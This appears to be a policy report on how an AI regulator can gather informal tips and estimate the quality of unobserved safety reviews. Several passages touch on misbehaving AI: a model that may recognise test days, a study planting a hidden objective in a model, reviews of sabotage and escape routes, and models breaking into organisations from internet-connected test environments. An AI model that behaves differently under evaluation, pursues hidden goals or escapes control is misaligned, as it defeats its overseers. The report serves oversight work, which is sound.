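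### What people say but don't write down

Reports mostly describe completed work. An engineer who planned 60 tests and finished 40 before the launch will usually write up the 40, and a reviewer who reads her report may never learn about the other 20. But the engineer may well mention them if an official asks her how the month went.

People also avoid writing down doubts that are vague, reflect badly on a colleague or could embarrass the company in court. Boeing's representatives, for example, apparently never told the FAA about the pilot's slow response to MCAS in the simulator. If they had still dealt regularly with a contact at the agency, as delegates did before 2005, one of them would at least have had a chance to mention it.

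Conversation can also uncover questions that the reviewer did not know to ask. The checklist that METR sent Anthropic in 2025 could include only the assumptions METR had thought of. For the same review, METR also drew on interviews with key employees, who could bring up things that were not on the list. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that interviews with developers' staff "help you find your blind spots."

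### Where to look and what to believe

A tip can help an official decide what to check even if it is too unreliable to justify a penalty. Suppose that 20% of a developer's 200 claims are unsound, and that staff who complain about a particular claim are right 60% of the time. An official who checks 20 claims at random can expect four of them to be unsound, compared with 12 if she checks only claims that staff have complained about. But if she penalised the developer based on complaints alone, she would be wrong in 40% of cases.

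She should therefore use the tip to decide where to look, and base her finding on what she sees there. The source's motives then matter much less. An engineer with a grudge may have reason to exaggerate, but the date in a test log is the same whoever told her to open it.

Officials should give informal reassurance much less weight than an informal warning. A developer can easily choose optimistic staff for an official to meet, and staff who know of a problem may prefer not to mention it. If an engineer says over coffee that the safeguards are fine, the official should still carry out any check she had planned.

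A tip also does little good if the agency doesn't follow it up properly. The SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's firm between 1992 and 2008 and still missed his fraud.

### How frauds come to light

The best evidence on the value of tips comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the frauds that management did not disclose itself, employees exposed 17%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

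Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became known, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. Money seems to have encouraged others to come forward. American law lets people who report fraud against the government claim a share of what it recovers, which matters most in healthcare because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of the frauds in industries where such rewards were generally unavailable.

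Tips play an even larger role in exposing frauds that employees and managers commit against their own organisations. For *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveyed its members about 1,921 such cases. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, while external audits uncovered 3%. Just over half of the tips came from employees.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to auditors, because a large company may have thousands of employees for every external auditor, and an audit of financial statements is not designed to catch a manager who inflates his expenses. We can conclude from the figures that an organisation would miss a lot without tips, but not that an hour spent listening to staff is more useful than an hour spent auditing.

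Figures like these also don't measure how many frauds remain hidden. If tips exposed 43 of 100 known frauds and another 100 are still hidden, tips exposed about 22% of the total. If another 900 are hidden, the share is about 4%. The survey results would be the same in both cases, because respondents can only report frauds they know about. The survey may also miss some kinds of fraud entirely, such as those where every employee who knows has a reason to keep quiet. Even if an AI regulator learns of most known problems from staff, it could still be unaware of most of the problems that exist.

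### Inspectors who work on site

A regulator can gather more information informally by stationing its own staff at the firm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. They have offices on site, attend meetings and walk around the plant. NRC rules require the owner to give them the same immediate access that regular employees get. The rules also forbid plant staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming, unless the inspector asks them to. This lets resident inspectors see ordinary work even though everyone at the plant knows who they are.

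Inspectors who work on site can see signs of a problem without understanding them. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed the information on. An AI regulator's resident inspector could similarly hear an engineer joke that a model "always knows when it's Tuesday" without realising that the team runs its safety tests on Tuesdays and that the model may be recognising them.

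American bank regulators also keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. Supervisors pay more attention to a bank if it is among the largest in its Federal Reserve district. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compared banks that got this extra attention with similar banks that did not. The banks that got more attention had safer loans and more stable earnings, but did not grow more slowly. This is encouraging evidence for close supervision, although the study cannot separate what examiners learned in conversation from what they learned in formal examinations.

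### Deference at the New York Fed

An examiner who spends years inside a bank may start to see things the bank's way. After the financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the crisis. His team interviewed about two dozen people there. His confidential 2009 report, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later released, described excessive deference to banks and a fear of speaking up. One interviewee said they had seen examiners begin to side with their bank within three weeks.

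Examiners deferred to the banks partly because they relied on them for information and thought a friendly manner would get them more of it. Friendliness that makes people willing to talk can therefore also make an examiner reluctant to act on what they tell her. Beim's evidence consists of interviews after a disaster, when people may be quick to fault their employer, so it cannot show how common the problem was.

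A later dispute suggests that the New York Fed had not entirely solved the problem. Carmen Segarra joined in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding, and the New York Fed fired her after seven months. It denied that her finding was the reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit. In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of about 46 hours of meetings she had secretly recorded, in which colleagues discussed how to challenge Goldman without seeming too confrontational.

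AI evaluators describe a similar pressure, although they don't work for regulators. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters. In its report on several companies, METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between them on capabilities or safety, though it stands by its conclusions.

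### Rotation and pairs

Regulators usually respond to this danger by rotating inspectors. The NRC limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. That is long enough to make close friends, but a much shorter limit would waste the knowledge and trust that inspectors build at a site. Staff at an AI developer are unlikely to confide in an inspector they have just met.

A regulator can also alternate between organisations instead of individuals. State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded these banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule was fixed, differences between the banks cannot easily explain the gap. This comparison, which a regulator with a single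 permanent team could not make, shows both agencies that at least one of them has a problem, but it does not establish which examiners were right.

Working in pairs might also help, since a developer would then have to win over two people, but the evidence for this is weaker than its popularity suggests. In a laboratory bribery experiment, *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), Jan Schickora found that requiring two people to decide together made corrupt decisions more common, apparently because discussion helped the pairs agree on the profitable choice. A game played for small sums is weak evidence of how professional inspectors behave, but it does suggest that two residents who share an office and eat lunch together could both come to side with the developer.

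A better pair might be a resident and a visitor from headquarters, with a new visitor every few months. The resident would know whom to ask about a strange result, and the visitor would have no friendships at the firm to protect. Each should write down their concerns before they compare notes, because otherwise the visitor will tend to adopt the resident's view of what is normal.

### What developers let their staff tell evaluators

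Anthropic seems to want METR's embedded team to get information informally from employees. Infobae quotes the company as saying that employees can share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for a few off-limits categories. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages them to do so. The company compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners but concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

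The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect mainly because examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change. METR can publish what it finds, but an engineer who confides in METR has not informed a regulator.

Employees may also hesitate to talk if they think a manager could find out. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters. METR's team uses computers that Anthropic issued, so an employee might prefer to say something awkward on a walk. An engineer would be even less likely to volunteer a doubt if the developer's staff watched the team at work, one of the measures against leaks that Reuters described.

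OpenAI controls these conversations much more tightly. UA.News reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo Research may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Mother Jones reports that Transluce, too, can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. If someone OpenAI has not selected approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

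A list can keep evaluators away from secrets they don't need, and it may direct them to the people who know most about their questions. But it works badly for problems nobody expected. Suppose that 200 people worked on a training run, OpenAI approves 20 of them, and five of the 200 know that a colleague skipped an important test. Even if OpenAI picked the 20 at random, there would be about a 59% chance that none of the five was among them. The five could still approach Apollo, but only if they were willing to let OpenAI know.

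OpenAI also limits what Apollo can publish from its discussions with employees. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Apollo says it cannot publish this information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule is sensible in principle because a remark can justify looking further but is a poor basis for a public accusation. However, asking for an attestation can expose the source. Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and if only three people knew, OpenAI can probably guess who told Apollo. Establishing the fact independently protects the source better, but it requires records that OpenAI may withhold. Apollo should therefore look for records first, and seek an attestation only if the source agrees or if so many people know the fact that revealing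 it wouldn't identify anyone.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for the outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research.

The three fired employees gave their accounts in posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI dismissed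 her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

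OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and agreed with the letter's recommendations. It declined to give further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

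Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company may have good legal reasons not to publish evidence against former employees, but it would also keep quiet if it had no evidence. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) observes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. He attributes this largely to the company's record, which is weaker evidence than a document about this case would be. He also accepts that there may be reasons OpenAI cannot share.

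The dismissals could discourage others from talking even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Both sides connect the case to contact with an outside evaluator, but neither has explained publicly which contact, if any, was improper. A colleague wondering whether to tell METR about a skipped test therefore doesn't know what is safe to say, and the easiest choice is to say nothing. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would take little effort and would help whichever account is true.

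Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI kept the relationship and included METR among the assessors it announced in November. But Korbak objected that embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors have the same access as employees and are not there just to do a specific job.

### Legal protection for people who speak up

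Until recently, some AI employees risked losing a great deal of money if they spoke out, even after they had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up his equity so he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that in May 2024 the company had removed clauses that required silence and let it take back stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In June, a group of current and former employees published an open letter complaining of a lack of whistleblower protection, as reported in CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

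California's 2025 transparency law filled part of this gap. It protects employees of frontier model developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. The developer may not retaliate if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that it has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

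These conditions exclude a lot of useful conversation. According to CalMatters, state law defines a catastrophic risk as a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or damage. An engineer who knows only that a colleague ran a test badly might struggle to connect that mistake to such an event. She would have a stronger case if the developer had made misleading public claims about the test, because the law also forbids those. The law offers little help to an employee who talks to an outside evaluator such as METR, because it does not list evaluators among the people to whom employees can safely report.

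California's November 2026 recommendations would extend the protection to contractors and former employees. Both groups can know a great deal, and former employees no longer fear dismissal, though they may still fear a lawsuit or a bad reference. It is less clear whether the change would cover embedded evaluators such as METR's staff, who work inside Anthropic but are neither employed nor paid by it. The legislature could settle this by explicitly including them, and could also protect employees who speak to any state-approved evaluator.

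The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors and former workers, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of violations of the AI Act. The AI Office also runs an encrypted channel for anonymous reports. But most frontier developers are American, and a European directive probably could not do much for an engineer in San Francisco who loses her job.

Even a strong whistleblower law mostly compensates people after they have suffered retaliation, and a court case can take years. Rewards could persuade more people to accept that risk, as they seem to have done in American healthcare, but California's AI law offers none. A regulator can protect its sources more reliably by making sure the developer never learns who they were.

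### Confirming an engineer's tip

Suppose a developer claims in a risk report that its new model refused 197 of 200 dangerous biology requests, and the reviewers accept the claim. At a conference, an engineer from the company tells an official that the team ran this test on an earlier version, three weeks before the end of training. The later training made the model more willing to help users, so the released version might refuse less often.

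The official should first ask the engineer how she knows, how many colleagues know, and what record would show it. The engineer explains that the test log and the release approval form both identify the model version. The official should ask her only to describe these records, because copying them could give the developer a legitimate reason to dismiss her.

The official should request the version identifiers and dates for every test in the report, along with the release form. She can then compare the records herself without telling the reviewers or the developer which test interests her. If only four people know about the mistake, asking the developer which version it used for the biology test would make all four suspects.

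Even this broader request could reveal that somebody talked if the regulator rarely makes it. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has tipped off the regulator about a version mistake. It expects the regulator to ask for identifiers after any such tip, and in 10% of inspections without one. When the request arrives, the developer should raise its estimate to about 34%. If the regulator asks for identifiers in every inspection, the estimate stays at 5%. The regulator therefore protects this engineer best by making the request routine before she speaks.

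If the log shows a version from 3 March and the form shows one from 24 March, the official can report the mismatch by citing the two documents, without mentioning the conversation. She should keep the engineer's name out of any file that the developer could obtain in a lawsuit. The mismatch does not prove that the safeguard is weak, so she should order a new test on the released version and have an expert interpret the result. She can also ask the reviewers how they established which version the developer had tested.

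If the identifiers match, the engineer may have been mistaken, or somebody may have entered the wrong identifier. The official can rerun the biology test on the released version, along with a few other tests so that it does not stand out. If the model still refuses about 98% of the requests, she can drop the matter without telling the developer that anyone raised it.

An imminent release would leave less time for this. The official could still ask for the identifiers of all the tests behind the release, but an unusually urgent request would be more likely to arouse suspicion. She should explain that risk to the engineer before sending the request, because the engineer may know of a safer record to ask for.

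## Judging the quality of work nobody observed

An official who confirms an engineer's tip has settled one claim out of 200. Her staff have time to check about 20, so she must decide how far to trust the 180 that nobody at the regulator has checked. She can estimate their quality in four ways: recheck a random sample, compare the faults that two reviewers found separately, plant faults to see how many a reviewer catches, or wait to see what goes wrong. Each estimate depends on an assumption that may be false.

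### Rechecking a random sample

Suppose the regulator picks 20 of the 200 claims at random, rechecks them thoroughly and finds nothing wrong. If 14% of all the claims were faulty, a sample of 20 would still contain no faulty claims about 5% of the time, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. The regulator can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is no higher than about 14%. (This treats the draws as independent. For a set of 200 claims, the limit is slightly lower, at 26 faulty claims, or 13%.) Dividing three by the number of clean checks gives nearly the same answer, 15%, and is easier to remember.

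A clean sample is still encouraging. If 20% of the claims were unsound, as the earlier examples assumed, 20 rechecks would all come back clean only about 1% of the time. But showing that nearly all the claims are sound takes many more rechecks. To be 95% confident that no more than one of the 200 is unsound, the regulator would need to recheck 155 and find no problems.

Sometimes the regulator only wants to know whether any claims are faulty. If 5% are, it needs about 59 independent draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one, or about 51 if it draws from the 200 claims without repeats. With 20 checks, the chance is about 66%. If exactly one of the 20 is faulty, the best estimate is that 5% of all the claims are, but the true rate could be as high as about 20%.

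These figures assume that the claims were chosen at random and that the staff recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half the faults, 20 clean rechecks are consistent with an error rate of up to about 28%. A regulator that chose 15 of its 20 checks on suspicion can use only the five random ones in this calculation, and five clean checks are consistent with an error rate of up to 45%. Clean results on the 15 suspicious claims are also reassuring, but the regulator can't quantify how much without knowing how well its suspicions predict faults.

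In AI, test results are the easiest claims to recheck, provided the developer has stored the version it tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, so rerunning a test on the current version might give a different result even if nobody made a mistake. They also want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible wherever feasible, which would make rechecks much cheaper. If the regulator could recheck 100 of the 200 claims and found no faults, it could be 95% confident that no more than four of the 200 were faulty.

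### Federal rechecks of nursing homes

In the United States, state inspectors visit nursing homes on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, a federal agency. Federal inspectors then reinspect some of the homes to measure how well the state inspectors did their job. *Nursing Homes* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office, analysed 976 of these repeat inspections from fiscal years 2002 to 2007. In 142 (about 15%), the state team had missed at least one serious fault, meaning one that had harmed residents or put them at risk of death or serious injury. In about 70%, it had missed at least one lesser fault.

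Auditors in Gujarat had a financial reason to overlook pollution. US nursing homes did not hire or pay the state inspectors who examined them, but the inspectors still missed serious faults. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) pointed to weak investigative skills and difficulty turning evidence into a correct finding. Reviewers of AI developers' safety work could also miss serious faults, even if the regulator freed them from every conflict of interest.

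The 15% is a share of all the repeat inspections, including those of homes that had no serious faults to miss, so it is not the rate of false passes. If only a third of the reinspected homes had such faults, the state teams would have missed at least one at about 45% of those homes. CMS also let its regional offices choose homes partly on signs of trouble, so GAO warned against applying the results to all state inspections.

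When federal inspectors rechecked state inspectors' work, they found missed serious faults in at least 25% of rechecks in nine states and in none in seven others. Some of this difference may be luck. In South Dakota, they found such faults in four of 12 rechecks. A state with exactly average inspectors would do at least that badly about 9% of the time, so a few of the 50 states probably would by chance. An AI regulator that ranked its reviewers after a dozen rechecks each could easily dismiss a good team.

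CMS tried to make the comparison fair by asking federal inspectors to arrive within 30 working days and to include at least half the residents whose care the state team had examined. Because a home can get worse between visits, CMS also asked them to say whether the state team should have found each new fault on the evidence available at the time. But CMS did not know that a considerable number of repeat inspections were missing from its database until GAO looked. When GAO returned to the subject in *Nursing Homes* (2010), it saw some improvement but considered the longer-term trend unclear.

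### Comparing what two reviewers found

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. A regulator can do the same with faults. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there must be about 30:

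total faults ≈ 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two lists together contain 25 different faults, so about five remain undiscovered.

This assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find a fault the first one missed as one the first one found. If both look in the same places, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 60 faults, 30 in the test scores and 30 in the security measures and release decisions, and both reviewers examine only the scores. They could produce the lists above, and the regulator would estimate 30 faults and miss the other 30. If the reviewers instead divide the work, the estimate is too high. If their lists had only two faults in common, it would be 150.

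AI reviewers often use similar methods and depend on the same records, so a regulator should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. The estimate is also rough, because small changes in the overlap can change it a lot. Seven shared faults instead of ten would raise it from 30 to about 43. Someone also has to decide which faults are the same. If one reviewer writes that a monitor misses long conversations and another writes that it stops reading after 50 pages, they may be describing the same fault or two different ones.

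The method adds little work where two teams are already examining the same thing. If METR and Accenture examined the same safeguard at Anthropic, for example, each could give the regulator a sealed list of faults before they discussed their findings. With separate lists from METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI could likewise have roughly estimated how many vulnerabilities in its monitoring both had missed. However, reviewers who work apart can't help each other, so the regulator might use the method for a few important claims and let the teams cooperate on the rest.

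### Planting faults for reviewers to find

A regulator can measure a reviewer more directly by planting faults itself. If it plants 20 and the reviewer finds 14, the reviewer seems to catch about 70%. Suppose the reviewer also finds 21 real faults. If it catches real faults at the same rate, there are about 30 of them, and it missed about nine. With only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would put the number of real faults between 24 and 46.

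In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Over the course of the study, they sent the reviewers the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor planted errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Two kinds of short training made only a slight difference. Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, likewise concluded from a review of ten studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

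Reviewers who rejected a paper had found more errors than those who did not. The most commonly noticed error was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted it, compared with less than 40% of the others.

Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the real reporting deficiencies in a group of clinical trials. Reporting deficiencies are a different kind of fault, so the comparison is loose, but the result should make a regulator suspicious of a high score on planted faults.

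The 30% figure is a poor forecast of how well experts who review AI developers' safety work will do, because they may have weeks or months and can often ask the developer questions. It is more relevant to reviewers who only read the developer's argument, because they resemble peer reviewers judging a paper without access to the laboratory.

Researchers have also planted faults in AI models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a group from Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. The experiment covered only one model and four teams, but it suggests that regulators could use planted faults both to grade reviewers and to measure how much less they find when a developer withholds some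 kinds of access.

To test reviewers safely, the regulator can plant faults in copies of records. It could alter a few results in a copy of a test log, add a dummy account to a copy of a permission list, or mix staged transcripts of misbehaviour with real ones. Nobody should test a reviewer by switching off a safeguard that protects the public or putting a false claim into a risk report that other people will read. A third party should hold a sealed list of the changes so that somebody can remove them all afterwards. The reviewers should know that such exercises happen, but not when. The developer should not choose the planted faults if it has an interest in its reviewers looking good.

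Planted faults may be most useful for testing the AI agents that help with reviews. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of their reading to such agents. Reading 500 staged transcripts would be tedious for a human, but an agent could do it in an afternoon. The regulator would learn how often the agent misses misbehaviour and which kinds it misses. The main danger is that the agent might recognise staged transcripts and read them more carefully than real ones.

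### Checks that people can see coming

A sample is a poor guide to the rest of the work if people knew in advance what it would contain. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. If the tasks compete for the same time, rewarding the easily measured ones more strongly draws effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Employers can sometimes do better by paying a fixed wage, because most people will put some effort into each task without a bonus.

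Suppose a review team has 100 hours to check two equal groups of claims, one about test scores and the other about whether the tests resemble the real danger. If the team splits its time evenly, it misses faults in 10% of the claims in each group. The regulator then announces that it will rerun some of the tests to check their scores, so the team moves 40 hours from the second group to the first. It now misses faults in 2% of the claims about scores and 30% of the other claims. The regulator sees a large improvement because it samples only the scores, but the overall rate of missed faults has risen from 10% to 16%.

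Some people go further and alter the work that reviewers will sample. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, partly because its staff had obtained stolen information about which audits the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, planned to inspect, and had then altered the records of past audits. Anyone who judged KPMG by those records would have been looking at work revised for inspection.

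Predictable inspections also let nursing homes conceal problems if they want to, according to an earlier GAO report quoted in California Healthline's *Nursing Home Violations Often Underreported, GAO Report Finds*. GAO acknowledged that state inspectors, for their part, may be more attentive when federal staff are watching. Besides the repeat inspections, federal staff accompanied state teams on 4,023 visits and rated their work. In South Dakota they gave no team a poor rating for its investigation or its conclusions, although a third of the state's repeat inspections revealed serious faults that a team had missed. Accompanied visits still have some value, because six of the nine states with the worst repeat results also had worse ratings than average.

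An AI regulator should therefore wait until the reviewers have finished, then sample from all the claims, including those that are hard to judge. A second opinion on whether a test resembles the danger will be less precise than a rerun score, but the reviewers will know that somebody might ask for one. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. One team could check scores and another could judge whether the tests are good, so that neither job takes time from the other.

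### The audit regulator's falling numbers

Every year, the PCAOB re-examines parts of audits by the largest accounting firms. It calls an audit deficient if the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The audited company's accounts may still be correct, just as an AI reviewer can do careless work and reach the right conclusion.

In 2025, the regulator examined 64 audits by each of the four largest firms. It reported three deficient audits in *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), three in *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), six in *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) and eight in *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026). In total, 20 of the 256 audits (8%) were deficient, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023.

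These percentages don't describe all the firms' audits. Of the 64 audits it inspected at each firm, the PCAOB picked 48 because it thought they carried more risk, four because they involved topics it wanted to study, and only 12 at random. Across the four firms, 19 of the 192 audits chosen for risk were deficient, or 10%, compared with one of the other 64. So at most one of the 48 random audits was deficient. That is more encouraging than the headline rate, but even one in 48 is consistent with a true rate of up to almost 10%.

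The number of deficient audits also fell among those that the PCAOB did not choose for risk, from 12 of 59 in 2023 to five of 63 in 2024 and one of 64 in 2025, so the fall is not just a result of choosing different risky audits. But these figures can't show whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient, because lenient inspectors would find fewer faults in both groups.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that leniency explains the drop from 2024 to 2025. It calculates that a drop this large would happen by chance only once in 14,000 times. Extending the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% or 17%. The SEC had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The post describes its explanation as speculative because the inspection process is confidential.

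CFO Dive reported that Ernst & Young attributes its improvement from 28% to 5% partly to several years of investment in technology. The PCAOB has also continued to find many faults elsewhere. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) gives rates of 34% and 33% for BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025. These findings count against the idea that the inspectors stopped looking for faults, but not against the blog's narrower suspicion that the biggest firms got special treatment.

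An AI regulator could avoid this ambiguity by testing its own inspectors. If it planted the same kinds of fault every year and its inspectors kept finding about 70% of them, a fall in reported deficiencies would probably mean that there were fewer deficiencies. If they found 70% one year and 30% the next, the regulator would know that its inspectors had become worse at finding faults. Brundage and colleagues also propose that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund published analyses of the quality of AI audits. These would help outsiders notice if the regulator became lenient.

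### What working papers show and hide

PCAOB inspectors judge an audit mostly from its *working papers*, the records that auditors keep of what they did and found. Reviewing one Deloitte audit this way, inspectors concluded that Deloitte had tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices its client used to record some of its revenue, and that one of Deloitte's samples was too small. Neither problem would have been visible in the published audit opinion.

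For an AI review, the regulator should ask for the prompts the reviewers tried, complete transcripts, interview notes, the software that scored the results, and a record of how the reviewers dealt with anything odd. With these, the regulator can tell whether the team tested a claim or only read it and found it plausible, and whether the final report left out a doubt that one reviewer raised.

Inspectors who rely on working papers can't see what nobody wrote down. The PCAOB points out that its inspectors have only the records the auditor kept and what the company made public. They have no direct access to the company's managers or books, so they often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong. A regulator that read METR's notes on Anthropic but never looked at Anthropic's own logs would have the same limitation, even if the notes were thorough and honest.

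Reviewers can also write the papers afterwards, or tidy them up. Automatic records make this harder. If a system logs every command with its time, the regulator can check whether a reviewer ran 50 tests over three weeks or all of them the night before the deadline. But AI makes it easier to produce impressive papers. An agent can write a careful-looking note on each of 10,000 transcripts, and the regulator may not be able to tell whether any person read the transcripts. The regulator should pick a few notes at random and ask the reviewer who signed them to explain the conclusions in person.

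### Whether later events count against a report

Later incidents will expose some bad reviews. Suppose reviewers give 100 safety reports a clean verdict, and within a year eight of these are followed by an incident the reviewers should have foreseen. At least eight of the verdicts were false passes. The true number is probably higher, because most faults don't cause a visible incident within a year. If one in four missed faults causes one in that time, about 32 of the verdicts were false passes, and if one in eight does, about 64 were. The regulator has to guess this fraction, and its estimate of false passes depends heavily on the guess.

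Financial audits have a fairly clear outcome to check against, because a company that discovers a material error has to correct its accounts. PwC had to revise and reissue its report on one of the 64 audits the PCAOB examined in 2025, after the company restated its accounts for reasons unrelated to the inspection. AI incidents are harder to match to reports, because each report covers particular models, dates and dangers.

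A good way to judge an expert review is to ask, as CMS does about nursing homes, whether the reviewers should have found the fault on the evidence available to them at the time. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that came to light in July 2026 are a good test case. Nine months earlier, METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

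The break-ins don't show that METR was wrong, because they involved newer models and caused no catastrophe. METR's review covered nine routes to disaster, including a model that escapes the company's control and operates on its own, and a model that sabotages research at a rival developer. None of these routes closely matches a model attacking a real organisation because someone left its test environment connected to the internet. METR's recommendations about incident tracking now look well founded, since Anthropic discovered its own cases only when it went back through old test runs.

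METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is a closer case because it covered companies' internal models only a few months before the break-ins. Outsiders can't see the private versions of the report, so they can't tell whether METR warned anyone about a weakness like those that emerged in July, but a regulator with copies could check.

The incidents would count most heavily against a reviewer who had confirmed that the test environments were isolated. Even among such reviewers, one who missed Anthropic's easy-to-find configuration mistake would deserve much more blame than one who missed the unknown flaw at OpenAI. Punishing reviewers for missing the OpenAI flaw would mostly teach them to refuse difficult jobs.

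If no reviewer was assigned to check the test environments, whoever set the scope of the reviews is responsible for the failure. The regulator can find such gaps by recording what each report that found no problems covered, and checking every new incident against that record. If an incident falls outside the scope of all those reports, the regulator should commission a new kind of review, but should not lower its opinion of the reviewers.

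### Matching the method to the claim

Few claims suit every method. The table applies three methods to five kinds of claim. It leaves out the overlap method, which works for all five kinds as long as two teams look for faults separately.

| Claim | Random recheck | Planted fault | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 98.5% of dangerous requests | Rerun the test on the stored version | Alter some results in a copy of the log | Outsiders break the safeguard after release |
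| Only 40 employees can copy the weights | Have people who are not on the list try | Add a dummy account to a copy of the access records | A theft, if anyone notices it |
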